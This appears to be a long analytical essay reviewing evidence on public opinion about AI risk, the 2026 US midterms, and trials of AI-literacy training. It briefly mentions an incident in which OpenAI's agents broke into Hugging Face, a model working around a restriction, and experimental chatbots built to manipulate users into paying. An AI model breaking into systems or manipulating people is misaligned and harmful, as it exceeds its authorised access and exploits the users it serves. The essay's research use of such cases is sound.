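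Participants in an older protest at Google sacrificed more than the signatories of the 2026 letter. In 2018 more than 3,000 employees signed a petition against the company's work on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse images, and Google decided not to renew the contract. The following year, Zhang and colleagues asked researchers what they would do if their organisation decided to work on lethal autonomous weapons, and 31% said they would resign or threaten to. These are only stated intentions, but resigning would be a personal sacrifice, whereas the 2026 letter asks the US government to act.

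The letter appeared a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, which suggests that the incident had some influence. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports that Sam Altman said the incident forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. If the breach persuaded employees to sign, they became more concerned without taking a course or reading the safety literature. But many may have been worried already and seen a good moment to say so.

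### Does unfamiliarity cause scepticism?

Field suggests that some scepticism about AI safety stems more from unfamiliarity with the research than from disagreement with it. If that is right, teaching engineers the literature should make many of them more concerned. The main evidence is that respondents who knew instrumental convergence better were less likely to agree that catastrophic risks are overstated. The correlation was −0.23, where 0 means no linear relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one. Its square is about 0.05, so familiarity accounts for roughly 5% of the variation in answers. Field concludes that the link between familiarity and concern is strong, but a correlation of this size is not. The sample was also small enough that the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about −0.4.

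Some individual differences look larger. Among respondents familiar with scalable oversight, 15% agreed that "we can always just turn off our AIs", compared with 41% of the rest. But only about 23% of the sample were familiar with the term, so the 15% represents three or four people.

Even a solid correlation would not show whether the knowledge or the attitude came first. Students who already worry about AI have a reason to read about it and will pick up the vocabulary along the way, while those who think the subject is science fiction will not read far enough to learn what "coherent extrapolated volition" means. The most concerned respondents in Field's data were also slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts, so a sceptic could argue on the same grounds that alarm about AI comes from not knowing enough engineering.

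The safety researchers are another problem. Field recruited most of them through a fellowship for people who work on AI safety, so they were bound to know the terms and very likely to be concerned. Adding such a group to a sample of conference authors can create a correlation by itself. On the five-point scale, the safety researchers averaged 1.57 for the claim that catastrophic risks are overstated, about 1.7 points below everyone else. Suppose they averaged 3.5 on the familiarity scale, which runs from 0 to 4, and everyone else averaged 1.1. If they made up seven of 86 respondents, and familiarity made no difference to anyone else's opinion, the correlation would be:

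(0.08 × 0.92 × 2.4 × −1.7) ÷ (1.35 × 1.19) ≈ −0.19

The first two numbers are the shares of respondents inside and outside the group, and the next two are the gaps in familiarity and opinion. The divisor contains the standard deviations, which measure the spread of the answers. Field reports the 1.19, while the 1.35 is an assumption that fits the published shares. With seven safety researchers among 111 respondents, the result would be about −0.15. Those seven people could therefore account for most of the correlation in the whole survey, which would be easy to check by recalculating it without them.

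The 2019 survey avoids this problem because Zhang and colleagues did not recruit a separate group of safety specialists. Respondents more familiar with AI safety gave it slightly higher priority, but the link was equivalent to a correlation of only about 0.12 and was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Moving from complete unfamiliarity to having worked on the topic was associated with a 0.4-point increase in priority on a scale from −2 to 2. The AI Impacts data also suggest a modest relationship. Grace and colleagues note that researchers who had thought more about AI risk seemed to give higher probabilities, but those who had hardly thought about it were not dismissive.

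Only an experiment can separate these explanations, and Field's survey included a small one. After rating nine statements about AI, respondents read one of four passages, chosen at random, and then rated the statements again. Three of the passages contained warnings:

- an extract by Stuart Russell, the co-author of a leading AI textbook, on why AI systems might not do what people intend
- Bill Joy's essay "Why the Future Doesn't Need Us", which concentrates on other technologies
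- a vivid near-future scenario from Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*

The fourth was a WIRED article about preventing malicious uses of AI, which mentioned neither human-level AI nor extinction and served as the comparison. Readers found Russell's extract the most convincing. Their concern rose slightly after they read the passages, but no passage produced a statistically significant change. One respondent complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

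Field takes the small shifts as support for the idea that experts' worldviews resist new arguments, but the experiment was too small to show this. Only 87 people reached the final third of the survey, about 22 per passage, and with groups of that size an effect smaller than half a point on the five-point scale would probably go undetected. The 24 people who had dropped out could also have distorted the comparison, for instance if sceptics quit more often when given the scenario than when given the magazine article.

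The reading took less than five minutes, and someone who rejects a page of Aschenbrenner may still change their mind after a term spent on the technical literature, or after watching a model they trained work around a restriction. A fair test of Field's idea would exclude engineers already working on safety and randomly assign a few hundred others to a proper course or a waiting list. Researchers would survey their views again months later and record whether they build anything differently.

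## What happens when people are told about AI risk: experiments and the political record

Talks and headlines about AI catastrophe can raise people's estimates of the danger when they are surveyed a few minutes later. Researchers know much less about whether the change lasts, whether people act on it and whether politicians respond.

### An hour at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, spoke at Harvard University about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he co-wrote about the danger of superhuman AI. After a 13-minute talk, the Harvard physicist Greg Kestin questioned Soares for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments, including that language models may be well placed to interpret human values because they learn from human data. The audience then asked questions for 13 minutes.

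*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares attendees' answers to an anonymous survey before and after the event. About 180 people came, and 89 answered both times. The main question asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment if AI companies went largely unimpeded. Respondents chose one of seven ranges. The average estimate, calculated from the midpoint of each range, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Twenty-nine people moved to a higher range, six to a lower one, and 54 stayed in the same range.

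| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

The 20% of experts who moved down were two people. The audience was also unusual. Before Soares spoke, 93% agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, compared with 70% of American voters in a 2023 poll.

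The study had no comparison group, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the arguments from social pressure. People who have just heard an author argue for a high number may feel they ought to give one, even anonymously. Surveying the audience of a different AI lecture would have helped to separate the two. Outside news is less of a concern than usual, since little can happen in an hour. Another 40 people answered only the first survey. If none of them changed their minds, the share who moved up falls from 33% to 22%. Soares was also evaluating his own talk.

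Kestin and Soares conclude that such events are most likely to shift newcomers. But newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the event. If hearing the arguments permanently raised people's estimates, experts should have started higher, because they had already heard a great deal. The effect may fade, or newcomers who choose to attend an event on human extinction may be unusually ready to believe in it. Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers, which is not entirely good, since they had spent only an hour listening to one speaker.

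Some advocates report larger effects from less exposure. In a pilot by Noah Wilson, who wants a mass movement for AI safety, participants spent an average of three minutes on educational material about catastrophic risks, and 79% said they were more concerned afterwards. But asking people whether their views have changed encourages them to say yes. The machine-learning experts in Field's study rated the same statements before and after reading a short passage, and their ratings did not change significantly.

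### Do warnings about extinction distract from present harms?

Critics complain that talk of extinction distracts from harms that AI already causes, such as biased decisions and fake pornography. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial and disputes it.

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three randomised experiments between February and June 2024, with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. A control group read nothing, and each of the other groups read five headlines with short lead texts about existential threats, immediate harms or benefits. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* to keep the style similar across groups.

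The extinction headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause existential harm by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the February experiment and by 0.25 in June. A quarter of a point is equivalent to one reader in four moving up a single step. Concern about immediate harms did not fall consistently. In May, readers of the extinction headlines rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, which just missed statistical significance after a correction for multiple tests. In the larger June experiment, readers of those headlines rated it 0.11 points higher, a difference that could easily be chance.

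The blog post *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* cites this result to argue that worries about AI tend to reinforce each other. The data support this claim only weakly. Extinction headlines raised AI's perceived capability to cause immediate harms by 0.18 points in February, but the smaller rise in June was not significant after correction.

Ratings are also an incomplete test of distraction, because participants could give every risk a high score. A newspaper's front page, a research budget or a legislature's timetable has limited room, so one subject can displace another even if nobody cares less about the displaced one. The review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) therefore treats the experiments as evidence about individuals and leaves open whether distraction occurs in agenda-setting, funding and regulatory attention.

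*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) also questions part of the institutional case. Critics say that talk of extinction fuels hype and investment, but the paper offers what it considers a simpler explanation, that ChatGPT attracted interest and investment, and the faster development that followed made people worry more about extinction. The paper accepts that talk about hypothetical future systems could distract from current harms if it explicitly played them down.

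### Jobs, children or extinction

Many campaigners care more about whether extinction warnings work than whether they distract. Trippenbach and colleagues recommend talking about jobs and children instead, based on a test with 1,063 Americans in October 2025. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes: children, jobs, inequality, mental health, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. In each of 15 questions, respondents picked the most and least compelling of four messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, prevents respondents from calling every message persuasive.

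Messages about jobs did best. Messages about children also did well, and their scores varied least from one message to the next. Messages about weapons of mass destruction ranked in the middle and those about existential risk ranked last, although respondents aged 18 to 24 ranked existential risk fourth of the six topics.

The method measures how strong each of the 18 messages is relative to the others, but not whether any of them would persuade people to act. A theme could therefore rank first even if none of the messages would. The aim was to find messages that would make people sign a petition or contact a representative, but respondents only judged the messages and didn't have to do either. Each theme also had only three messages, so one weak message could noticeably lower its average, as a message about an AI therapist did for mental health.

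The ranking also fits poorly with one explanation Trippenbach and colleagues offer, that people reject messages that remind them of death. Messages about weapons of mass destruction remind people of death too, yet they did better than messages about inequality. Abstractness seems the more likely problem, since most people can picture a bomb more easily than a loss of control over software.

A concrete example may help persuade people that AI is risky. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups that heard scripts on AI risk in late July and mid-August 2026. The first script relied on warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, which liberals found fairly convincing but conservatives did not. The second replaced the warnings with an account of the Hugging Face break-in by OpenAI's agents, and catastrophic risk then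 seemed much more plausible to both groups.

This evidence is only qualitative. The researchers also changed other parts of the script, for example by admitting that the subject sounds like science fiction, and the summary doesn't say how many people took part. But the evidence suggests that the 2025 ranking may be out of date, since those respondents had no such incident to think about.

Participants in the first round supported all six policies in the script, including mandatory incident reports and an off switch, whether or not they worried about catastrophe. This favours near-term messages, at least for a campaigner who wants moderate regulation. The case for such messages is weaker for a group such as MIRI, which wants to stop frontier development altogether, because a voter who supports safety tests out of concern about chatbots and children has no obvious reason to support a global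 halt.

A message about AI's near-term effects can win support for something other than AI safety. *AI Is Colliding With America's Affordability Crisis* (2026), by the political message-testing firm Blue Rose Research, summarises survey experiments on more than 1,000 videos and finds that economic populism about AI raised support for Democrats more than other topics did. Its sample script includes a promise of a new job, healthcare and secure housing for people whose jobs AI takes, paid for by corporations and billionaires, but no measures to make AI systems safer.

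The script also says that AI is "projected to eliminate 75% of our jobs" within five years. *Polling as Propaganda* (2026), from the technology think tank ITIF, objects that research doesn't support anything close to that figure, so the test partly measures how well a false claim persuades. That objection seems right, and it applies to any message test that measures persuasion without checking accuracy.

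Extinction warnings can therefore change what people believe about extinction, while messages about jobs and children appear more likely to make a general audience care about AI. The better choice depends on the law a campaign wants. The AI Now Institute's *A Roadmap for Action* urges advocates to prioritise issues rooted in people's lives, and its goal is to curb the power of the AI industry. A campaign with that goal can address jobs directly, rather than using them to draw attention to a different issue.

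### Whether it lasts and whether people act

Kestin and Soares did not contact their audience again, and Hoes and Gilardi report no follow-up. The argument about voters holds only if people keep their new beliefs until the election and act on them.

Hoes and Gilardi came closest to measuring action. They recorded whether participants supported and signed a petition for responsible AI development, but the article's main text doesn't report the results. Signing a petition takes only a few seconds, so it would be a modest test of whether people act.

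*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) notes that in other fields, effects on attitudes do not always match effects on behaviour. Its experiments found sizeable effects on political behaviour, but they tested persuasion through conversation with a chatbot and did not study warnings about AI risk. They show that researchers can measure actions within an experiment.

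A trial of whether AI warnings lead people to contact politicians would need many participants, because few people ever do so. If 2% of participants would write to their representative within a month anyway, and a message raised this to 3%, detecting the difference reliably would take about 3,800 people in each group. Hoes and Gilardi recruited enough people in total for a two-group trial of that size, so cost should not rule one out. The researchers would also need evidence that people had written, such as letters sent through a tracked page, because some people asked a month later would report letters they had only meant to write.

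### AI in the 2026 midterms

Democrats won both houses of the US Congress in November 2026, after the first national campaign in which AI was a prominent issue. According to WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms And AI* (2026), candidates from both parties campaigned on job losses, electricity bills that voters linked to data centres, and children's use of chatbots. *AI fears, profits play yin-yang roles in CA* (Walters, 2026) reports that Democrats spent more than $100 million on advertisements that portrayed Republicans as too friendly to AI companies, and cites an NBC poll in which 56% of voters called AI and data centres a "crucial or major factor" in their vote.

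Commentators disagree about how much AI affected the result. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, says that anger over data centres helped Democrats win. Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, for the AI newsletter Transformer, argues that AI does not seem to have decided people's votes outside some local races and ballot measures.

The NBC figure doesn't show that AI changed the result, because a lifelong Democrat can truthfully call AI a major factor and still have voted as usual. In Pew's October poll, supporters of Democratic candidates were already more likely than supporters of Republicans to call AI very important. Finding out whether AI made a difference would require evidence about voters who switched, or a comparison of similar districts with and without a data-centre dispute.

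The results of the AI industry's election spending are also ambiguous. Super PACs are groups that can spend unlimited sums on elections if they don't coordinate with candidates. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, reports that most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs backed lost. Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler (2026), in *Dems made Big Tech a foil*, put the spending on the South Carolina senator at $4.8 million, in a state that Trump had carried by 18 points. But Republicans lost in many places that year, including to opponents who hardly mentioned AI, and any group that backs Republicans in a Democratic landslide will look unpopular, regardless of its cause.

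Better evidence comes from what the super PACs did before the vote. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes them changing tactics in response to a bipartisan backlash. *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms* (HR News, 2026) reports from Sledge's analysis that the two largest networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries, but only 5% of their direct spending went to contested general elections. If the backlash caused that retreat, public opinion changed the behaviour of a powerful lobby without any new law. However, Public First, one of the two networks, supports stricter rules and gets much of its money from Anthropic. Its retreat suggests that candidates were wary of all AI money, or that both networks thought primaries were better value.

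Voters dealt with AI most directly in local ballots. Merchant (2026), in *A generative election*, counts 41 measures on data centres and says voters decided against data centres in all but one. The Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* (2026) adds that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio, and that some only required extra approval or changed zoning rules. These votes still affected what companies could build.

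Hashim also thinks strong AI legislation is now much more likely. That could be true even if AI decided few votes, because Democrats are more willing to regulate the industry and any Democratic landslide, including one caused by grocery prices, would improve a bill's prospects. Trahan (2026), in *Voters want rules for AI. Democrats are ready to write them*, goes further and argues that voters backed AI guardrails. Lori Trahan is a Democratic member of Congress with her own AI liability bill, so she has a strong incentive to read the result that way.

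### Campaigns, incidents, jobs and data centres

Voters heard about warnings, incidents and local disputes over AI within the same few months. In September 2026, an Anthropic researcher resigned and posted publicly that colleagues believed AI "could kill us all by the end of the decade". The New Republic's *Dems Want to Regulate AI. But Will AI Money Divide Them?* reports that in the same week, Anthropic said it had stopped attempts to use its models to develop biological weapons. The Blaze's *Poll* (2026) describes a Politico survey taken from 13 to 15 September, just after Amodei's essay and while warnings from Anthropic's staff were in the headlines. In that survey, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI would destroy humanity, and 48% wanted a pause in development. We can't tell how much of this concern was new without a survey that asked the same questions a month earlier.

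By March 2026, Blue Rose Research ranked AI 29th of 39 issues, but it was rising faster than any other. The Hugging Face incident in July and the September warnings came later, so they cannot explain that rise. In the firm's March polling, 79% already worried that the government had no plan to protect workers from job losses caused by AI.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that between 2023 and 2026, the share of liberals concerned about AI ending humanity rose from 42% to 61%, while the share of conservatives went from 45% to 44%. The two groups probably heard different accounts of the same events, or trusted different people to explain them, since new models and incidents alone should have made both groups more worried.

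Opposition to data centres seems largely separate from fear of extinction. Majorities in both parties oppose data centres locally, and Talking Points Memo's *AI Isn’t Conscious But Are Its Feelings Getting Hurt?* describes the two concerns as distinct. Someone who votes against a data centre because of the electricity bill has not endorsed a safety test, so a campaign about extinction can't count the ballot results as support. A halt to construction could still slow AI development. Hashim cites a Goldman Sachs warning that short-term moratoria might affect about 45% of planned US data-centre expansion.

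The effects of incidents are harder to separate from those of campaigns. Engagious ran its second round in mid-August, several weeks after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face break-in, but most participants had never heard of the break-in. It could affect them only once somebody told them about it, and the first script, which did not mention it, had persuaded conservatives much less. At least in those groups, the effect seems to have depended on both the incident and the campaign.

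### A state law and a revoked order

New York's RAISE Act requires developers of the most capable AI models to publish information about their safety protocols and disclose safety breaches. It is a useful test of the voter argument because it became law before AI was a major election issue. State assembly member Alex Bores wrote the bill, and the legislature passed it in June 2025.

A moratorium on state AI laws, which Congress was then considering, could easily have voided it. Transformer's *Who really won the moratorium fight?* recounts how narrowly the moratorium failed. Senator Marsha Blackburn announced a compromise on it with Senator Ted Cruz but backed out less than 24 hours later, and the moratorium collapsed.

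In December 2025, Transformer reported that New York Governor Kathy Hochul was trying to turn the bill into something like SB 53, California's AI transparency law, and described her changes as gutting the bill. Hochul signed an amended version later that month.

Bores also became the first target of Leading the Future, an industry-funded super PAC. Weigel (2025), in *Trump’s AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, thought at first that the attack had helped Bores, a little-known legislator, by giving him publicity. But an affiliate of the super PAC later spent millions against him, and he lost a 2026 congressional primary despite support from Public First's side. Candidates can lose a crowded primary for many reasons, so the defeat doesn't prove that voters rejected the RAISE Act or that money decided the race. It might still discourage other legislators from writing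 similar bills.

The July incident, the September warnings and the November ballots came too late to explain the law. A determined sponsor got it through, and the governor weakened it, while most voters were paying attention to other things. That fits the claim by Trippenbach and colleagues that elites and institutions settle issues the public ranks low. The case also shows that a safety law can pass without a mass campaign, although perhaps in a weaker form than its sponsor wanted.

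President Biden's executive order on AI shows that such rules may not last. In The Contrarian's *Memo to Democrats*, a former White House official who worked on the order recalls trying to make policy without a real public mandate, because the average American did not yet know enough about AI. The second Trump administration quickly dismantled that work. Public demand might have made this politically harder, but executive orders are easy to revoke in any case, so lack of support may not be why the order didn't survive.

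### How far policy follows opinion

Even large public majorities often fail to get the policy changes they want. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page, in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), examined 1,779 proposed policy changes in the United States between 1981 and 2002. When about 80% of the public favoured a change, it happened about 43% of the time. After accounting for what affluent people and interest groups wanted, they found that average citizens' preferences had almost no independent effect. Critics reply that affluent and average Americans agreed on most of the proposals, which makes the two groups' influence hard to separate.

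*The Democratic Deficit in the States* (2012), by Jeffrey Lax and Justin Phillips, studied 39 policies across the 50 states and found that states where more people supported a policy were considerably more likely to have it. Yet policy matched the majority view only about half the time, though more often on salient issues. This supports campaigners who want to make AI more important to voters instead of winning over more supporters. It doesn't prove that a campaign can make an issue salient, since issues often become prominent because of events.

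The AI Policy Institute's *New Polling* (2026) reports that 81% of likely voters preferred guardrails on AI, both in toss-up House districts and in states with competitive Senate races. Gilens and Page found that policy changes with about that much public support were adopted 43% of the time. That rate may not hold for AI, though, because "guardrails" is not a specific bill.

WilmerHale counts 55 Democratic senators, so Democrats would need at least five Republicans to reach the 60 votes that most bills need to get past a filibuster. Overriding a presidential veto would take two thirds of the House and 67 senators, including at least 12 Republicans. National Law Review's *Blue Wave, New AI Rules?* (2026) predicts hearings first and then real momentum for frontier safety legislation, but warns that many proposals may not become law before the 2028 elections. It gives the best odds to bipartisan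 measures such as children's online safety and controls on chip exports. Children's safety was also one of the strongest themes in the message test. Export controls were one of the six policies that Engagious put to its groups, where conservatives worried more than liberals about China getting the chips.

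## Trials that teach people how AI systems fail

The argument about users holds only if people who learn how AI systems fail reject more wrong answers without rejecting more right ones. Researchers have tested parts of this with lessons ranging from a text students read in about four minutes to a 20-hour course for doctors. The results are mixed, and the shortest lesson may have done more harm than good.

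### A four-minute text

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested 36 Estonian students in their last year of high school on eight maths puzzles. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of ChatGPT's answer, which was right for four and wrong for four. Students either used that answer or picked one of four others.

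Before starting, 19 of the students, chosen at random, read a text about how ChatGPT works, where it goes wrong and how to use it wisely, with screenshots of real mistakes. They spent an average of 4.3 minutes on it. The other 17 read only the general introduction.

The taught students accepted 48.7% of the wrong answers and the untaught students 55.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. But the taught students rejected 36.8% of the right answers, while the untaught students rejected 19.1%, and that difference was statistically significant. On average, a taught student accepted about 0.3 fewer wrong answers and rejected about 0.7 more right answers than an untaught student.

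We can combine the two results by calling a choice misplaced if the student accepted a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Since half of the answers were wrong, the shares of misplaced choices were:

Untaught: 0.5 × 55.9% + 0.5 × 19.1% = 37.5%

Taught: 0.5 × 48.7% + 0.5 × 36.8% = 42.8%

Most people wouldn't keep using a tool that was wrong half the time. With a more accurate tool, right answers make up more of the total, so the habit of rejecting them costs more. If students accepted and rejected answers at the same rates whatever the tool's accuracy, the totals would be:

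| Share of AI answers that are wrong | Misplaced choices, untaught | Misplaced choices, taught |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 22.8% | 38.0% |
| 50% | 37.5% | 42.8% |
| 71% | 45.3% | 45.3% |
| 90% | 52.2% | 47.5% |

On these figures, the lesson helps only if the AI is wrong more than about 71% of the time. That threshold is the rise in rejected right answers (17.7 points) divided by the sum of that rise and the fall in accepted wrong answers (7.2 points). Real users would probably notice how often a tool failed and adjust, so the rows for 10% and 90% are rough estimates.

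The calculation also treats both mistakes as equally bad, which they often aren't. The office loses four minutes if the benefits clerk rejects a correct summary and goes back to the letter, but a claimant may lose an allowance if the clerk accepts a wrong one. With a tool that is wrong 10% of the time, the lesson would still be worthwhile if accepting a wrong answer did more than about 22 times as much harm as rejecting a right one. That is quite possible in a benefits office, provided the clerk does reread the letter.

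When students rejected a wrong answer, they usually failed to find the right one. They chose correctly in 22 of 69 cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. They also missed some obvious mistakes. In one puzzle about a faulty scale, ChatGPT's working gave an object a weight of −200 grams, and 19 of the 36 students still accepted its answer.

These numbers all come from a tiny sample, so the lesson's true effect on accepting wrong answers could plausibly be anything from a fall of 27 points to a rise of 13. Puppart and Aru also excluded five students who had skimmed the lesson in under 30 seconds. This is understandable in an experiment, but a school's results would include such students. Once a student declined ChatGPT's answer, it disappeared from the options, so anyone who had declined a correct answer could no longer choose it. A student who sensibly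 wanted to solve the puzzle before comparing answers with ChatGPT would therefore count as under-reliant.

Puppart and Aru suggest that the lesson failed because it didn't make students think more slowly, and the taught group took no longer to decide. Students who spent longer on wrong answers accepted fewer of them, but students who spent longer on right answers also rejected more of those, so slower students may simply have been harder to convince. The lesson may instead have had little new to teach about mistakes. Taught students felt better informed than the others about how ChatGPT works and how to use it, but not significantly more so about its limitations.

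Short texts have worked elsewhere. Puppart and Aru cite a trial by Morrill and Noetel in which a five-minute text reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. They also cite one by Chiang and Yin in which over-reliance fell after people read a short warning that the AI performed worse on unfamiliar data. Such a warning helps people judge when to be suspicious more than a list of ChatGPT's general failings does. This might explain the different results, although the earlier experiments also used simulated AI systems, which people may trust differently from ChatGPT.

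### Fifteen minutes in the role of a chatbot

Some lessons about AI teach people to resist its influence rather than to spot its factual errors. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) tested an interactive tutorial called LLMimic, in which people play the part of a large language model (the kind of AI behind chatbots) in training. They predict the next word of a text, imitate example answers and then choose the replies that earn the highest reward. They also see how a model picks up stereotypes and how it can use emotional appeals. The tutorial takes about 15 minutes.

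The researchers randomly assigned 274 American adults to the tutorial or to an 11-minute video on the history of AI. Each participant then used one of three chatbots. One asked for a donation to Save the Children, another tried to get money from them for no stated reason, and the third helped them book a hotel while promoting certain hotels as "featured".

People who did the tutorial had 42% lower odds of going along with the chatbot. Odds differ from probability, so if half of the control group went along with it, about 37% of the tutorial group would. The result was only just statistically significant, and the data are also compatible with almost no effect.

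The persuasion rate fell in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal. Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may build a general resistance that also blocks legitimate persuasion, similar to the rise in rejected correct answers in Estonia. They also see some signs of better judgment. Among people who agreed to pay, those who had done the tutorial gave the charity an average of $72, compared with $63 in the control group, and gave the malicious chatbot $43, compared with $61. But only a dozen or so people in the control group agreed to pay the malicious chatbot, so a few large sums could account for the difference in payments to the chatbot. Everyone also knew that no real money would change hands, which makes it easier to be generous or careless.

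The tutorial raised people's ratings of their own AI literacy by about four points on a 70-point scale, but those ratings did not predict who gave in, so the gain doesn't explain the resistance. Trust in AI doesn't explain it either, because it fell by about the same amount in both groups. The tutorial may simply have made people more wary by showing them examples of manipulation minutes before a chatbot tried to persuade them.

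### Two hours in a French school

The most encouraging results come from a workshop in which pupils practised using a chatbot. *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) studied 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French middle school, 76 of whom attended a two-hour workshop on how chatbots work and fail. In small groups, they predicted whether a prompt (an instruction to a chatbot) would get a good answer, tried it, judged the answer and revised the prompt if necessary.

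Two days later, all the pupils used a chatbot to work on six science problems, each with a suggested prompt. Half of the prompts were good, and half left out information the chatbot needed, so its answers were usually vague or incomplete. The researchers didn't tell the pupils that half of the prompts were flawed.

| | Workshop | No workshop |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted a weak prompt | 51.5% | 66.7% |
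| Accepted a good prompt | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after accepting a weak prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Average score for the final answers, out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

Unlike the Estonian text, the workshop seems to have made pupils suspicious mainly when they had reason to be. The difference for good prompts could be chance. Even if it is real, the pupils who attended misjudged fewer prompts overall, about 39% compared with about 44% for the others. The workshop would reduce misjudgments as long as more than about 24% of the prompts were weak, a much lower break-even point than in Estonia.

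Rejecting a good prompt also did the workshop pupils little harm, because they tended to write an adequate one themselves. Pupils in the control group scored more than four points lower on problems where they rejected a good prompt than on problems where they accepted one. This suggests that practice may matter because people who distrust a machine need to be able to do better themselves, which most of the Estonian students could not.

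Pupils did not choose whether to attend the workshop, but the school assigned whole classes by timetable rather than at random, so one class may have been better at science or had a stricter teacher. Another 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test because of end-of-year scheduling. If they were weaker on average, their absence would have made the workshop group's results look better. These factors probably don't explain all of the difference in follow-up questions, because it is so large, but they could well account for the one-point difference in final scores.

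The pupils were also judging prompts more than facts. Clerc and colleagues say that their workshop and tests did not cover checking an answer against outside sources or deciding when not to use AI. A benefits clerk has to check answers this way, because a summary with the wrong date can look complete.

### Consultants who learned to prompt

Few trials have randomly assigned training to workers. The best of them, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, gives reason for caution about what the training contains. It describes a 2023 experiment that gave some of 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants access to GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable model. Some of those with access also received videos and documents on how to write effective prompts. Performance could affect the consultants' bonuses, so they had better reasons to try than most participants in experiments.

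About half of the consultants had to invent and market a new shoe, a task GPT-4 was good at. Graders gave those who had studied the prompting materials an average of 5.86 out of 10, slightly but significantly more than the 5.68 for those who had GPT-4 but not the materials. Consultants without AI scored 4.38.

The other consultants advised a fictional company on which of its brands had the most potential. The researchers had designed this task to mislead GPT-4. A spreadsheet appeared to contain everything needed, but details in the interview notes changed the answer.

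| | No AI | GPT-4 | GPT-4 and prompting materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right brand | 84.5% | 70.6% | 60.0% |
| Average time taken | 38 minutes | 31 minutes | 26 minutes |
| Coherence of the argument, out of 10 | 5.9 | 6.9 | 7.3 |

The training appears to have made consultants worse at the task the AI got wrong. The drop from 70.6% to 60.0% falls just short of the usual standard for statistical significance, so it may be due to chance. But the trained group also finished significantly faster, which is consistent with relying on GPT-4 more and reading the interviews less carefully.

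Graders who did not know which brand was correct rated the arguments of people who had used AI as more coherent, even when those arguments favoured the wrong brand. Clients or managers might react the same way. A well-organised argument makes an error harder for the next person to catch, so over-reliance could do more harm than the share of wrong answers suggests.

The materials covered how to use AI effectively, so this study did not test teaching people how it fails. It does show that someone can become better at using an AI system without becoming better at judging when to use it. An employer that buys a popular prompting course to reduce mistakes could see them increase.

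*Scaffolding Human–AI Collaboration* (Farach, Cambon and colleagues, 2026) describes another, much less informative workplace experiment. It compared two kinds of training for 388 employees of the clothing retailer Gap. One group learned the features of Microsoft's AI assistant Copilot, and the other learned to treat it as a "thought partner", like a smart intern. Among the best documents, the second group's were better, but the researchers, who work for Microsoft, list serious problems with the comparison.

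The experiment randomly assigned pairs of employees to the two types of training, but one group attended in the morning and the other in the afternoon, so the time of day could have affected the results. The afternoon group had also just tried a joint exercise in which 77 people never managed to meet their partners. The analysis included individual documents from only 210 employees, and the AI model's grades were sensitive to document length. The grades covered understanding of the problem, strategy and completeness, but nobody counted how many of Copilot's mistakes the employees caught. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether encouraging people to see an AI system as a partner makes them argue with it more or defer to it more.

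### Twenty hours for doctors

These lessons may have been too short. The longest course in any of these trials lasted 20 hours and taught doctors in Pakistan what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports how 44 of the course's graduates responded to bad advice.

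Between June and August 2025, each doctor had 75 minutes to diagnose six fictitious patients from written descriptions. They could consult recommendations from GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model. For 22 randomly chosen doctors, the researchers planted errors in the recommendations for three of the six patients.

Doctors who received sound advice scored 84.9% on a measure of their diagnoses, reasoning and proposed next steps. Those who received the flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. The flawed advice also reduced how often the doctor's first choice of diagnosis was correct, from 90.5% of cases to 76.1%.

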